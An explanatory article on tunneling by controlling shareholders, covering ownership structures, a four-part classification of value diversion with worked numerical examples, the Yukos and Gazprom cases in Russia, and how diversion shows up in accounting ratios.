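# Tunneling and Private Benefits of Control: How Controlling Shareholders Take Value from Co-owners

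## How controlling shareholders can take value from co-owners

Tunneling is the transfer of value from a company, or from its minority shareholders, to whoever controls it. The controller may be a person, a family or another company. A controller might sell goods to the company at too high a price, buy its factories for too little, or buy newly issued shares for less than they are worth. The owners who do not control the company are called minority shareholders, even if together they hold most of its shares.

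### Shares, votes and control

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim to a fraction of the firm's profits and assets, which economists call a cash-flow right. It also gives a vote, mainly for the board of directors, which appoints the managers and approves large transactions. Cash-flow rights are proportional, so 30 percent of the shares brings 30 percent of the dividends. But whoever gathers a majority of the votes at the shareholders' meeting can often choose the entire board. *Coase versus the Coasians*, which compares financial regulation in Poland and the Czech Republic, reports that in the 1990s Czech law let a holder of 51 percent of the votes appoint every director, whereas in Poland a holder of 20 percent could elect one.

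In practice, a controller needs much less than half the votes, since many small shareholders never vote. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed firms in each of 27 mostly rich economies. It treated 20 percent of the votes as usually enough for effective control, and most of the owners it identified this way were also part of the firm's management. Except in economies with very good shareholder protection, relatively few firms lacked such an owner, who was typically a family or the state. The sample left out companies wholly in private or government hands, so it probably understates how common family and state control is. *Corporate Control around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016) covered more than 40,000 listed firms in 127 countries and also found large differences in the type of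 control.

Some controllers need an even smaller stake. A firm can issue two classes of shares, one of them without votes; if half its capital is non-voting, 10 percent of the capital buys 20 percent of the votes. A controller can also build a pyramid, in which he controls one listed company that controls another, or have firms in the chain own shares in their own shareholders. La Porta and colleagues give the example of Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company. Its founder and chairman, Peter Munk, held 79.7 percent of the votes in a holding company called Horsham but only 7.3 percent of its capital, and Horsham held 16.3 percent of Barrick. Multiplying the two capital stakes gives Munk a claim to about 1.2 percent of Barrick's profits through Horsham. La Porta and colleagues use the case to illustrate ownership, not diversion. It also shows a weakness in their 20 percent rule, which classifies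 Barrick as having no controlling owner even though they thought Munk evidently controlled it.

### Two conflicts

For much of the twentieth century, writers on the corporation worried about managers. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolph Berle and Gardiner Means, described American companies whose shares were spread among so many small holders that professional managers ran them without answering to anyone. Such managers own little of the company, so when they waste its money, nearly all of the loss falls on other people. They tend to benefit themselves through high pay, perquisites such as the company jet, growth for its own sake, and protection against dismissal. But the shareholders together hold the votes, so they can combine to replace the board, or a bidder can buy up the shares and replace it. The firm can also pay its managers partly in shares so that they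 gain when the price rises.

Unlike a salaried manager, a controlling shareholder can't be dismissed, and he can dismiss managers through the board he chooses. He also gains far more from a higher share price. If he holds 30 percent of the shares, he gains 30 of every 100 added to the firm's value. La Porta and colleagues point out that this gives him strong reasons to watch the managers and raise profits, and discourages him from diverting the firm's resources, because he bears his share of the loss. Minority shareholders benefit from both effects. But if he diverts resources anyway, they have no remedy, because he outvotes them at meetings, and if they sell, the price already reflects what buyers expect him to take. Since he often owns other businesses, he tends to take value through contracts, asset sales and share issues between the firm and those businesses. The amounts are usually larger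 than what he could take through salary and perquisites.

Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, observe that pyramids and shares with extra votes give control to families who often have little real capital in the firm. These families decide with other people's money, as managers do, but nobody can remove them. A controller with 7.3 percent of the capital bears 7.30 of every 100 he takes from the firm, compared with 30 for a controller with 30 percent.

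### The Czech word and the economists' definition

The word "tunneling" comes from the Czech Republic. In the early 1990s, Czech citizens could buy vouchers for 1,000 crowns and exchange them for shares in state companies. The program privatized almost half of state-owned enterprises within two years. Many people handed their vouchers to investment privatization funds, which became large shareholders in the companies. *Coase versus the Coasians* describes the typical scheme that followed. The managers of a fund and of a company it partly owned agreed to set up a new entity, possibly offshore, that they controlled jointly. The fund sold its shares in the company to this entity below the market price, at the expense of the fund's investors. The company might also sell the entity assets or output too cheaply, at the expense of the company's minority shareholders.

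Czech securities law did little to prevent tunneling. Owners could sell large blocks of shares off the exchange at any price, and the buyers did not have to disclose who they were or make an offer to the remaining shareholders. Šuterová (2020), in *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation*, compared the funds' performance with a standard model of expected returns for a given level of market risk and concluded that tunneling was less extensive than critics had claimed. Such a test can miss tunneling so widespread that it also lowered the market benchmark.

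The Czech word for tunneling, *tunelování*, implied a crime. Krejčí (2023), in the linguistic study *Чешкият глагол tunelovat и неговите деривати*, cites a 1998 dictionary of new Czech words that defines it as a fraudulent financial operation meant to secretly drain property from a prospering firm or bank. The economists who brought the term into academic use dropped the element of fraud. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, use it for any transfer of a firm's assets or profits to its controlling shareholder, lawful or not. One of their main conclusions is that "much of the tunnelling is legal", meaning that it is consistent with statutes and with the principles judges apply.

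Two European cases show how controlling shareholders can take value from co-owners. The Swiss firm Sarcem owned 51 percent of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker. Marcilli's two minority owners complained that Sarcem allowed it to export only through Sarcem, which then resold the machines at an excessive markup and kept the difference. An Italian court declined to appoint an investigator because Sarcem's conduct fitted the group's overall policy. In Germany, Volkswagen owned 75 percent of Audi and bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, a price based on Volkswagen's own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14 percent stake. The German Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint because it held that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of good faith or loyalty.

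Johnson and colleagues chose well-known cases, which show that courts in rich countries permitted such dealings but not how often the dealings occurred. They argue that judges in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain are harder on controllers, because those judges ask whether the terms were fair as well as whether the transaction had a business purpose. The difference may be smaller in practice for routine dealings. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2011) note in *Law and Tunneling* that in the United States, approval by directors without a personal interest usually settles the matter. They knew of no successful US suit over the fairness of everyday transactions between a company and its insiders.

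### Four kinds of tunneling

The same three scholars sort tunneling by what the controller takes. In its fuller version, which Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2014), in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, set out, the classification has four parts:

- **Cash-flow tunneling** diverts part of the firm's current earnings and leaves its lasting assets alone. The firm overpays the controller's other company for supplies, undercharges it for output, or pays insiders too much for their services. The practice can go on year after year.
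- **Asset tunneling "out"** removes lasting assets for less than they are worth. The asset may be a factory, a patent or a business opportunity, and all of its future earnings go with it.
- **Asset tunneling "in"** makes the firm overpay for assets that the controller or his other companies own.
- **Equity tunneling** raises the controller's share of the firm at the minority's expense without changing what the firm owns. Cheap share issues to insiders belong here, and so do freezeouts, in which a controller forces the minority to sell to him for less than fair value.

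Atanasov and colleagues compare the firm to a grove of apple trees that grow better together. Cash-flow tunneling is stealing some of this year's apples. Asset tunneling "out" is stealing some of the trees, which may leave the others less productive, and asset tunneling "in" is overpaying for more trees. Equity tunneling is stealing claims to ownership of the grove. The same insiders can do all of these, and Atanasov and colleagues find every kind at the Russian gas company Gazprom.

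Suppose, for example, that a firm without debt is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, worth 10 each. The controller holds 30 and minority shareholders hold the other 70.

(a) The controller's own trading company buys the firm's output for 20 a year less than the market price. The trading company gains 20 a year and the firm loses 20, of which 6 falls on the controller's own shares and 14 on the minority's. The controller therefore gains a net 14 a year. To turn this into a single sum, assume that the firm earns 100 a year and that investors want a 10 percent return, which makes it worth 1,000. If they expect the underpricing to last forever, they will value the remaining 80 a year at 800, and each share at 8.

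Suppose a controlling shareholder with a 30 percent stake buys a plant worth 200 from the firm for 100. The firm takes a one-time loss of 100, of which the minority shareholders bear 70. They would lose the same amount if the firm instead bought a plant worth 100 from him for 200 (tunneling "in"). The loss is larger when the plant makes the firm's other assets more valuable. If losing it also cuts the value of the remaining plants by 50, the minority loses 105 in all, and the controller still comes out 55 ahead. Nobody gains the extra 50, so economists call it a deadweight cost. The controller bears only 15 of it, which is too little to deter him.

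(c) He issues himself 100 new shares at 5 each. The firm receives 500 and is now worth 1,500, but it has 200 shares, so each share falls from 10 to 7.5. The minority's 70 shares drop from 700 to 525, and he gains the 175 they lose. Nothing has left the firm. His stake has risen from 30 percent to 65 percent, so he no longer needs anyone else's votes. A pre-emptive right, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares in proportion to their holdings, would have protected any minority shareholders with the money to use it. Neither Czech nor Polish law gave them this right in the 1990s.

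| | Before | (a) Output sold too cheaply forever | (b) Plant sold too cheaply | (c) Cheap new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Number of shares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Price per share | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Value of the minority's 70 shares | 700 | 560 | 630 | 525 |
| Moved from the minority to the controller | – | 140 | 70 | 175 |

Taking a little every year can thus cost the minority more than one conspicuous asset sale, if the controller keeps it up. He can also make the gain permanent by buying out the minority. Suppose that in case (a), with the price at 8, he buys all 70 minority shares at the market price. He pays 560 and then owns all of a firm that is worth 1,000 once he stops underpaying it. Atanasov and colleagues point out that a freezeout at the full market price can still be far below what the shares would be worth without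 tunneling, because the price already includes the expected loss.

The same reasoning supports the objection that not every such transfer is a wrong. An investor who buys at 8, expecting the diversion, earns the 10 percent he wanted and has lost nothing. The loss falls on whoever held the shares when the market first came to expect the diversion, possibly the founder who sold them to the public. Atanasov and colleagues accept that whether tunneling is unfair to minority shareholders depends on what they paid. But the argument holds only if investors judge the risk correctly, at least on average. A shareholder who paid 10 and did not foresee the share issue in (c) has lost 2.5 a share.

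A loan from the firm to its controller is the standard example of a transaction that involves several kinds of tunneling at once. Suppose the firm above lends him 100 at 3 percent when a bank would charge 8. The firm gives up 5 a year in interest, which is cash-flow tunneling. If the loan is so large that the firm must pass up good investments for lack of cash, it resembles asset tunneling "out". If he will repay only when times are good, he holds something like a put option, a right to pass his losses to someone else. This is a form of equity tunneling because it increases his share of the firm's value in bad times. A strong enough controller has that option even before he borrows anything. In their 2011 article, Atanasov and colleagues cite Bernard Ebbers, the head of the American telephone company WorldCom, who borrowed $415 million from it as it was failing.

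The boundaries of the classification are unclear in other places too. A short lease at an inflated rent looks like cash-flow tunneling, but if the lease runs for most of the asset's life, it looks like an overpriced purchase. When one company in a group rescues another on easy terms, the rescuer's minority shareholders lose value through tunneling, while those of the rescued company gain, which economists call propping. Atanasov and colleagues leave aside the argument that such transfers may be a reasonable way for a group to share risk where outside finance is hard to get.

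### Private benefits of control

Private benefits of control are anything of value, monetary or not, that a controller gets from control and does not share with the other shareholders. They include the controller's gains in the three cases above, so tunneling and private benefits overlap heavily, but they differ in two ways.

Many private benefits involve no transfer out of the firm. Johnson and colleagues exclude from tunneling the appointment of relatives to executive posts, excessive investment, and resistance to takeovers that would raise the firm's value. A controller may enjoy all of these, along with influence and social standing. Some private benefits cost minority shareholders a good deal, but a founder who enjoys being chairman and is good at it costs them nothing by doing so.

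The second gap is between what the controller gains and what the others lose. In the version of (b) where the remaining plants lose value, his private benefit is 55 and the minority loses 105. An estimate of private benefits can therefore understate the harm when diversion is wasteful, and overstate it when the controller mostly enjoys things that cost the others little. How much he takes depends on what he stands to lose by it, and the loss on his own shares is only part of that.

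Private benefits also affect who ends up in control. La Porta and colleagues argue that where the law protects minority shareholders poorly, a controller who loses control becomes a minority shareholder whom the next controller can exploit. He would therefore keep more votes and be slower to sell shares, even when he wants to raise money or spread his risk. If he does sell control, the buyer pays for its private benefits as well as for the dividends. Atanasov and colleagues count such a sale as equity tunneling when the extra price reflects what the buyer expects to take from the remaining shareholders.

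## Gazprom and Yukos: asset stripping and share dilution in Russia

### How insiders gained control

Between 1992 and 1994 the Russian government privatized about 15,000 firms employing more than 60 percent of the country's industrial workers. As in the Czech program, citizens could exchange vouchers for shares or hand them to a fund, and could also sell them. Dyck (2002), in *The Hermitage Fund*, explains that the government needed the support of people inside the firms. One of its most popular schemes therefore let workers and managers buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a nominal price. Voucher auctions took place around the country, many with little public notice.

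Outsiders thus came to own shares in thousands of firms but had little say in them. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of the voucher funds that might have monitored managers on outsiders' behalf. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, they found that these funds, which held shares in about 5,000 firms, had little influence because insiders dominated the firms.

These sales largely left out the oil and mining industries. In 1995 the government badly needed cash, and Vladimir Potanin, the chairman of Uneximbank, proposed that Russian banks lend it money and take shares in oil and mining companies as security. If the government failed to repay, the banks would keep the shares. The banks ran the auctions themselves and largely agreed beforehand who would get what, and foreigners could not bid for the most attractive companies. The winners gave significant support to President Yeltsin's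 1996 re-election campaign. The government then failed to repay, as everyone had expected, and the banks kept the shares.

One of the winners was Bank Menatep, which Mikhail Khodorkovsky controlled. It bought control of the oil company Yukos for about $400 million and had acquired 90 percent of the shares by 1997, according to *Yukos Oil* (Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov, 2003). Khodorkovsky admitted the price was low but said he was also taking on $3 billion of debt. Russian investigators later claimed that Laguna and Reagent, two supposedly independent companies in the purchase, had belonged to him (The Moscow Times, *Russian Investigators Say Khodorkovsky's Yukos Acquired Illegally*, 2016). By then he had spent ten years in prison and was a prominent opponent of the government, so the claim should be treated with caution.

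Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had favored rapid mass privatization, but by *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they had come to think it was likely to cause massive self-dealing in any country that lacked the institutions to control it. Fox and Heller, in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (2000), put more weight on how the government drew firms' boundaries and on the shares it gave to insiders. Yukos fits both explanations. It was a holding company whose production subsidiaries had their own outside shareholders, who had little legal protection.

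### Yukos: cheap oil from its own subsidiaries

Yukos bought crude oil from its subsidiaries and resold it. Because it controlled both sides of the purchase, it could choose the price. Setting prices between firms under common control is called transfer pricing, and a controlling shareholder can use it to move profit to whichever firm he owns more of.

Suppose the controller holds 90 percent of the holding company, which holds 51 percent of a subsidiary. If the holding company underpays the subsidiary by $1, the subsidiary's outside shareholders lose 49 cents and the holding company gains them. The controller's share of that gain is about 44 cents. The holding company's small shareholders get the other 5 cents, so at this stage they profit from the tunneling.

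He can gain more by adding a trading company that he owns outright. If the dollar ends up there, he keeps all of it and loses 46 cents on his shares, for a net gain of 54 cents. Now the small shareholders of the holding company lose as well.

Kraakman and colleagues put Yukos's revenue in 1996 at $8.60 a barrel, about $4 less than it should have been. The shortfall was in Yukos's own accounts, which suggests that much of the money bypassed Yukos as well as its subsidiaries. Its two main subsidiaries at the time, Yuganskneftegaz and Samaraneftegaz, produced 34.1 million tons of oil (about 250 million barrels) in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Russian oil major Yukos implements western-style reorganization*. If they produced roughly as much in 1996 and all of it sold at the same discount, the missing revenue came to about $1 billion, more than twice what Menatep had paid for Yukos.

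Yukos still sold its oil through trading companies in 2000. The European Court of Human Rights, in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia*, recounts the Russian tax ministry's finding that Yukos used 22 of them that year, in low-tax parts of Russia such as Mordovia and Kalmykia. On paper they were entirely independent of Yukos, but their only business was to commission it to buy crude from its own subsidiaries on their behalf and then to sell it. The ministry was claiming tax from Yukos, so it had a reason to describe the network in the worst light. Its complaint was also about lost tax rather than harm to shareholders, since moving profit to a low-tax region costs the state money even if every shareholder gets a fair part of it.

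### Yukos: new shares in the subsidiaries

In August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Menatep lost heavily on government bills and then defaulted on loans from three foreign banks, which held Yukos shares as security. *Yukos's debt to western creditors may improve its standing* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1999) reported that foreigners would own one-third of Yukos. It expected this to help the company, because respected banks would have representatives on its board and investors would trust it more.

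But a controller who has lost a third of the holding company has a stronger reason to move value out of it. Yukos's three production subsidiaries, which by then included Tomskneft, planned to issue large numbers of new shares. Kraakman and colleagues describe how the subsidiaries offered these shares at very low prices to obscure offshore companies instead of to all existing shareholders. The result was dilution, the loss existing shareholders suffer when a firm sells new shares to someone else for less than they are worth.

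Suppose a subsidiary has 100 shares, of which Yukos holds 51 and outside shareholders hold 49. The subsidiary would be worth 1,000 if it received a fair price for its oil, but years of underpriced sales have driven its share price down from 10 to 1. It now sells 200 new shares to an offshore company at the market price of 1 each.

| | Before the issue | After the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the subsidiary with fair oil prices | 1,000 | 1,200 |
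| Number of shares | 100 | 300 |
| Value per share | 10 | 4 |
| Outside shareholders' 49 shares | 490 (49%) | 196 (16%) |
| Yukos's 51 shares | 510 (51%) | 204 (17%) |
| Offshore company's 200 shares | – | 800 (67%) |

The offshore company pays 200 for shares worth 800. Its gain of 600 comes from the outside shareholders, who lose 294, and Yukos, which loses 306. If foreign banks own a third of Yukos, they bear about 102 of Yukos's loss, although they own no shares in the subsidiary. A rule that new shares must sell at the market price gives little protection here because earlier tunneling has already lowered that price, as in a freezeout.

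The outside shareholders could have stopped this, because Russian company law required three-quarters of the votes for a private sale of new shares to chosen buyers, and Yukos did not have that many. Kraakman and colleagues report that just before the meetings, a judge ruled that the minority shareholders were acting together in breach of competition law and barred them from voting. The proposals then passed. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues add that Yukos moved some meetings at the last minute to places 300 miles away.

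The new shares also gave Yukos a strong bargaining position. In the example, an outside shareholder who expects the issue to go ahead would accept any offer above 4 for a share worth 10. Yukos offered to exchange the subsidiaries' shares for its own, on terms that Yousef-Martinek and colleagues call ridiculously low compared with what investors had paid. Because the Russian stock market fell 93 percent between October 1997 and October 1998, it would be better to compare the terms with what the oil fields could earn at honest prices. Kolchin, writing in the journal *Prism*, says that Yukos and another oil company, TNK, eventually forced the minority shareholders out of their subsidiaries.

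### Gazprom: gas, fields and shares

The state was the largest shareholder in Gazprom, the Russian gas monopoly, with about 38 percent in the mid-2000s, but in the 1990s the company's managers ran it largely as they chose. The case study by Atanasov and colleagues describes what the managers took.

In 2001 Gazprom agreed to deliver gas to the Yamal-Nenets region of Siberia in place of $200 million in taxes. The gas then sold abroad at world prices for an estimated $5.5 billion. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that the region received most of that money. They calculate that if Gazprom had booked the full amount, its operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) would have been 52 percent that year instead of 29.

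The lasting assets went mainly to Itera, a private company with undisclosed owners. In 2001 Gazprom sold Itera 32 percent of Purgas, a subsidiary with a large gas field, for $1,200. After public complaints, Gazprom's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, valued the stake at $400 million and concluded that the deal had favored Itera, but could not establish whether Gazprom's managers were among Itera's owners. Selling an asset too cheaply is tunneling only if insiders benefit. The price is hard to explain otherwise, but nobody proved that they did.

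Gazprom also lost fields through joint ventures. It would put reserves into a venture with a little-known partner, and the venture would later issue new shares that Gazprom did not buy. This diluted Gazprom's stake, just as share issues had diluted minority stakes in the Yukos subsidiaries, and the state lost value along with Gazprom's private minority shareholders.

Hermitage Capital, a Russia-focused investment fund that owned Gazprom shares and was campaigning against its management, estimated that Gazprom lost a tenth of its gas reserves in such ways between 1997 and 2001, worth about $200 billion at Western prices. The dollar figure depends almost entirely on the price used. Gazprom reported reserves equivalent to 196 billion barrels of oil in 2006. A tenth of that is about 20 billion barrels, so Hermitage was valuing each barrel at about $10. At $1.39 a barrel, the stock market's valuation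 of Gazprom's reserves in 2006, the loss would be about $27 billion. The market price understates the loss because it already allows for expected tunneling, while Western prices overstate it because Gazprom had to sell much of its gas inside Russia at low regulated prices.

The insiders bought shares cheaply too. In the partial privatization of 1994, buyers at closed auctions acquired a third of the shares. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the prime minister and a former head of Gazprom, was rumored to be a major buyer, though nobody proved it. From 1995 Gazprom had the first right to buy any shares offered for sale, and it could refuse to register a new owner it had not approved. These restrictions held the price down, because few people will pay full price for a share that the company may refuse to register, and Gazprom and its insiders could buy at the lower price.

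Gazprom also bought television stations and newspapers that had criticized the government. Atanasov and colleagues count these purchases as tunneling "in". The government's benefit was political, so no account of who received money would show its size.

### What Gazprom's share price shows

In 2000 the government began to crack down and replaced Gazprom's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, with Alexei Miller, who recovered subsidiaries and assets reportedly worth billions of dollars. Atanasov and colleagues use the change to test how tunneling had affected Gazprom's value. They compare its share price with the book value of its assets, its yearly earnings, and its reserves in the ground.

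| | Gazprom, 1999 | Gazprom, 2006 | Large oil and gas companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value divided by book value | 0.1 | 1.77 | 2 to 3 |
| Share price divided by earnings per share | 5 (in 2000) | about 10 | 9 to 15 |
| Market value per barrel of reserves | $0.026 | $1.39 | $5.40 to $23 (in 2008) |

The three ratios respond to different kinds of tunneling. If Gazprom sells its gas to an intermediary at half price, its earnings and share price both fall, so its price-earnings ratio may hardly change. If investors fear that it will hand over gas fields next year, the share price falls while this year's earnings stay the same, so the ratio drops. By 2006 Gazprom's price-earnings ratio was within the range for foreign companies, but its value per barrel of reserves was still a quarter of the figure for Brazil's Petrobras. Atanasov and colleagues read this as a sign that investors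 saw some remaining risk of asset loss but feared it much less than before, and that Gazprom was still selling cheaply and overpaying for purchases.

Some direct evidence supports that second point. Between 2003 and 2004 Ukraine raised its charge for carrying Gazprom's gas to Europe by about 1 percent, but Gazprom reported that its costs had risen by about 35 percent.

The comparison can't show how much of the recovery came from less tunneling. Russian shares were close to the bottom of a crash in 1999, and oil prices then rose sharply, which would have lifted Gazprom's value under any management. Regulated domestic gas prices would also keep the value of its reserves low even without theft. The change in the price-earnings ratio is better evidence than the fifty-fold rise in value per barrel, because higher energy prices raise both the share price and earnings.

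### What regulators and courts did

The best-known success of Russia's securities regulator, the Federal Securities Commission, concerned Sidanco, an oil company that Potanin's Uneximbank controlled. In December 1997 Sidanco issued convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Foreign investors with 4 percent of the company complained that it had excluded them from the issue, so their stake would shrink when the buyers exchanged their bonds. Two weeks later the British oil company BP paid $571 million for 10 percent of Sidanco, which valued the whole company at $5.7 billion and the foreign investors' 4 percent at nearly $230 million. One of them, the Hermitage fund, had paid about $12 million for its 2 percent in 1996.

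The Commission announced on 17 February 1998 that it was annulling the issue, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Oil Company Share Issue Revoked*. Kraakman and colleagues instead describe a settlement under which minority shareholders also got cheap shares. Both accounts may be right, if the threat of annulment led Uneximbank to settle. Either way, the controllers gave in under simultaneous pressure from a regulator, foreign investors and the sale of a large stake to BP.

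The Commission's success did not last. In the spring of 1998 its chairman, Dmitri Vasilyev, told a reporter for Euromoney's *Laying down the law in Russia* that in Russia "the shareholder is always right". By November 1999 he had resigned. After a court returned a porcelain factory to managers it had ruled had privatized it illegally, he warned of a mass exodus of investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cracks in Russia's Grand Plan*. The Commission could not order investigations and depended on courts to enforce its rulings, which Dyck writes the courts often threw out or ignored.

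Controlling shareholders could also use the courts, as the barred votes at the Yukos subsidiaries showed. Bankruptcy was another way to take assets. Sidanco later went into bankruptcy, amid complaints of irregular proceedings, and a rival, Tyumen Oil, gained control of its main producing subsidiary, Chernogorneft. Under the eventual deal, described in Oil & Gas Journal's *Tyumen to transfer key subsidiary to Sidanko*, Tyumen's owners agreed to return Chernogorneft free of debt and received just over 25 percent of Sidanco. BP, one of the largest oil companies in the world, needed this negotiated deal to keep the 10 percent of Sidanco it had bought. Vasilyev's survey of these fights, *Corporate Governance in Russia*, also lists manipulated share registers and rival boards of directors claiming to run the same company.

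Hermitage's manager, William Browder, concluded that publicity worked better than lawsuits. In April 2002 the fund sued to strip Gazprom's auditor of its license and asked for a seat on Gazprom's board. Russian courts dismissed the suits, and Browder did not get the seat. But newspapers around the world covered the accusations, and Gazprom's shares rose 88 percent between January and July. The new management had already been recovering assets for some time, so the price might have risen without him.

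### Yukos changes course

Around 2000 Khodorkovsky began trying to win over the shareholders he had been squeezing. Yukos hired a finance chief from the oil services company Schlumberger, started publishing accounts under American rules, brought in foreign directors and paid dividends. Aris (2000) reported in *Shareholder abuser Yukos seeks to win over sceptical oil investors* that the share price had already risen by 1,000 percent. According to Institutional Investor's *Russian evolution*, it rose from 10 cents in mid-1999 to $9.01 a little over three years later, and Khodorkovsky's 36.3 percent stake was worth about $7.3 billion. He told the magazine that everything Yukos had done was meant to raise the share price.

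Khodorkovsky had several reasons to stop diverting money from Yukos. A controller can divert money only while he keeps control, and he cannot easily sell the right to do it. He can sell shares that other investors trust, or use them to buy another company, as Yukos planned to do when it announced a merger with its rival Sibneft in 2003. By the time Khodorkovsky changed course, he had also largely got rid of the outside shareholders in Yukos's subsidiaries, so there was less left to take from them.

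Anatoly Chubais, who had run the privatization program, had predicted something like this. He said of the new owners, "let them steal and take their property", because they would then become decent administrators of it. The Yukos share price is weak evidence that reform created the value, although the company seems to fit his prediction. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues note that oil rose from $10 a barrel in early 1999 to $28 a year later, and that Yukos cut its production cost from $9.50 a barrel to $5.50 in 1999. The margin between the oil price and the production cost therefore grew from $0.50 to $22.50 a barrel, before transport and tax. Investors would not have expected $28 to last, but even a much smaller increase would have multiplied the profits of a company that was barely covering its costs.

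Some of the reforms were also weaker than they seemed. Yukos promised not to issue new shares without the approval of 75 percent of the votes plus one share. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues point out that its managers held more than 75 percent at the time, so they could still have approved an issue on their own. The promise began to constrain them only after their stake had fallen to about 61 percent. At the end of 2000 the shares stood at about $2, and many investors still thought them a gamble. Most of the rise in the share price came afterward, as Yukos met its announced targets and oil prices stayed high.

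The recovery ended when the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003 and pursued Yukos for back taxes, partly over its network of trading companies. By August 2004, analysts at the Moscow brokerage Troika Dialog had allowed for the risk of expropriation by setting a target price several times lower than their own forecast of Yukos's cash flows implied. Atanasov and colleagues report that shareholders finally received even less than this target.

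## Coca-Cola Enterprises and Indian business groups: finding diversion in company accounts

### Marcilli and the price of a machine

Outsiders could estimate that Yukos was missing about $4 a barrel in 1996 because crude oil has a world price. Most goods traded between related companies have no such price. The two minority owners of Marcilli, the Italian machinery maker, faced this difficulty when they complained about the markup that its Swiss parent, Sarcem, took on Marcilli's exports. They sued after Sarcem's chief executive became Marcilli's president in 1982. According to Johnson and colleagues, they said the markup was so high that it cost Marcilli market share. They also accused Sarcem of selling the machines under its own trademark, overcharging Marcilli for services such as trade fairs, and paying its bills late.

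A 51 percent owner could profit from letting Marcilli lose customers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Marcilli builds each machine for 60 and Sarcem spends 5 selling it. Customers will buy 100 machines a year at a price of 100, or 75 at 110.

| | Fair price to Marcilli | Low price to Marcilli, high price to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcem pays Marcilli, per machine | 95 | 80 |
| Customers pay Sarcem, per machine | 100 | 110 |
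| Machines sold | 100 | 75 |
| Marcilli's profit | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Sarcem's profit on resale | 0 | 1,875 |
| Sarcem's total, with 51% of Marcilli's profit | 1,785 | 2,640 |
| Minority owners' 49% | 1,715 | 735 |

Sarcem gains 855 and the minority loses 980. The other 125 is a deadweight loss, because the two firms together earn less at the higher price. Sarcem still prefers the higher price because it keeps all of its own markup but only 51 percent of what Marcilli earns. If Sarcem paid Marcilli 80 and resold at 100, it would make only 2,520.

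Italian law did not let minority shareholders sue for damages without Sarcem's consent, so the two owners asked a court to inspect the company. The court refused, citing the group's overall policy and holding that Marcilli's president owed his duty to the whole group, including Sarcem. The statutory rules on conflicts of interest covered only votes of the board or the shareholders' meeting, and Sarcem had acted through day-to-day business. As a result, nobody compared the prices Sarcem paid with what an independent exporter would have paid.

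### What each kind of tunneling does to the ratios

Without an investigator, outside shareholders have only the published accounts. Atanasov and colleagues work out where each kind of tunneling should appear in them. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, so selling cheaply to the controller or buying overpriced supplies from him lowers it. Excessive pay and overpriced services count as overhead, so they lower the operating margin but not the gross margin. By this reasoning, Sarcem's markup would have reduced Marcilli's gross margin, while its charges for trade fairs would have reduced only the operating margin.

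Detecting asset and equity tunneling requires ratios that include the balance sheet or the share price. Return on assets is operating profit divided by the book value of assets, and Tobin's q is the firm's market value divided by the same book value. Atanasov and colleagues consider a debt-free firm that earns 10 percent on its assets and whose investors want a 10 percent return. The table applies their formulas to that firm, assuming that losing half the assets makes the rest 10 percent less profitable and that after one such loss investors still see a 50 percent chance of another.

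| | Return on assets | Tobin's q | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tunneling | 10% | 1.00 | 10 |
| The controller diverts a quarter of earnings every year | 7.5% | 0.75 | 10 |
| Investors see an even chance that he will take half the assets | 10% | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| He has taken half the assets for nothing ("out") | 9% | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| He has replaced half the assets with worthless ones ("in") | 4.5% | 0.32 | 7.1 |
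| Investors see an even chance that he will halve the minority's stake | 10% | 0.75 | 7.5 |

Asset tunneling "in" reduces return on assets by far the most because accountants record a purchase at the price the firm paid. If the firm pays 200 for a plant worth 100, the extra 100 goes on the balance sheet as an intangible asset such as goodwill. The firm's profit is then low relative to its recorded assets, and it may also have to write off part of the excess each year as a cost.

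Asset tunneling "out" is much harder to see afterward because the assets and their earnings leave the accounts together. If investors believe it won't happen again, Tobin's q even rises, from 0.71 before the theft to 0.90 after it, so a shareholder who looked only at ratios might think the firm had improved.

All of this assumes that the accounts record real transactions, even if at unfair prices, which was not the case at Parmalat or Satyam.

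### Coca-Cola's bottler

Coca-Cola owned all of Coca-Cola Enterprises, which bottles and distributes its drinks, until 1986, when it sold 51 percent to the public. Keeping just under half let Coca-Cola leave the bottler's results out of its consolidated accounts, on the claim that it did not control the bottler. Atanasov and colleagues call this claim a thin pretense, because most of the bottler's directors were executives of one of the two companies, large investors in Coca-Cola or consultants to it.

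Coca-Cola had two obvious ways to take profit from Coca-Cola Enterprises. The bottler bought its syrup from Coca-Cola, spending $1.2 billion on it in 1993, or 40 percent of its cost of goods sold. It also bought bottling plants from Coca-Cola, along with the franchise rights to sell Coca-Cola's drinks. Syrup has no market price, so Atanasov and colleagues compare the bottler's average ratios for 1987 to 1996 with those of four other listed bottlers.

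| | Coca-Cola Enterprises | Four other bottlers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 46.4% | 33.8% |
| Depreciation and amortization, share of sales | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Operating margin | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Return on assets | 5.7% | 10.5% |
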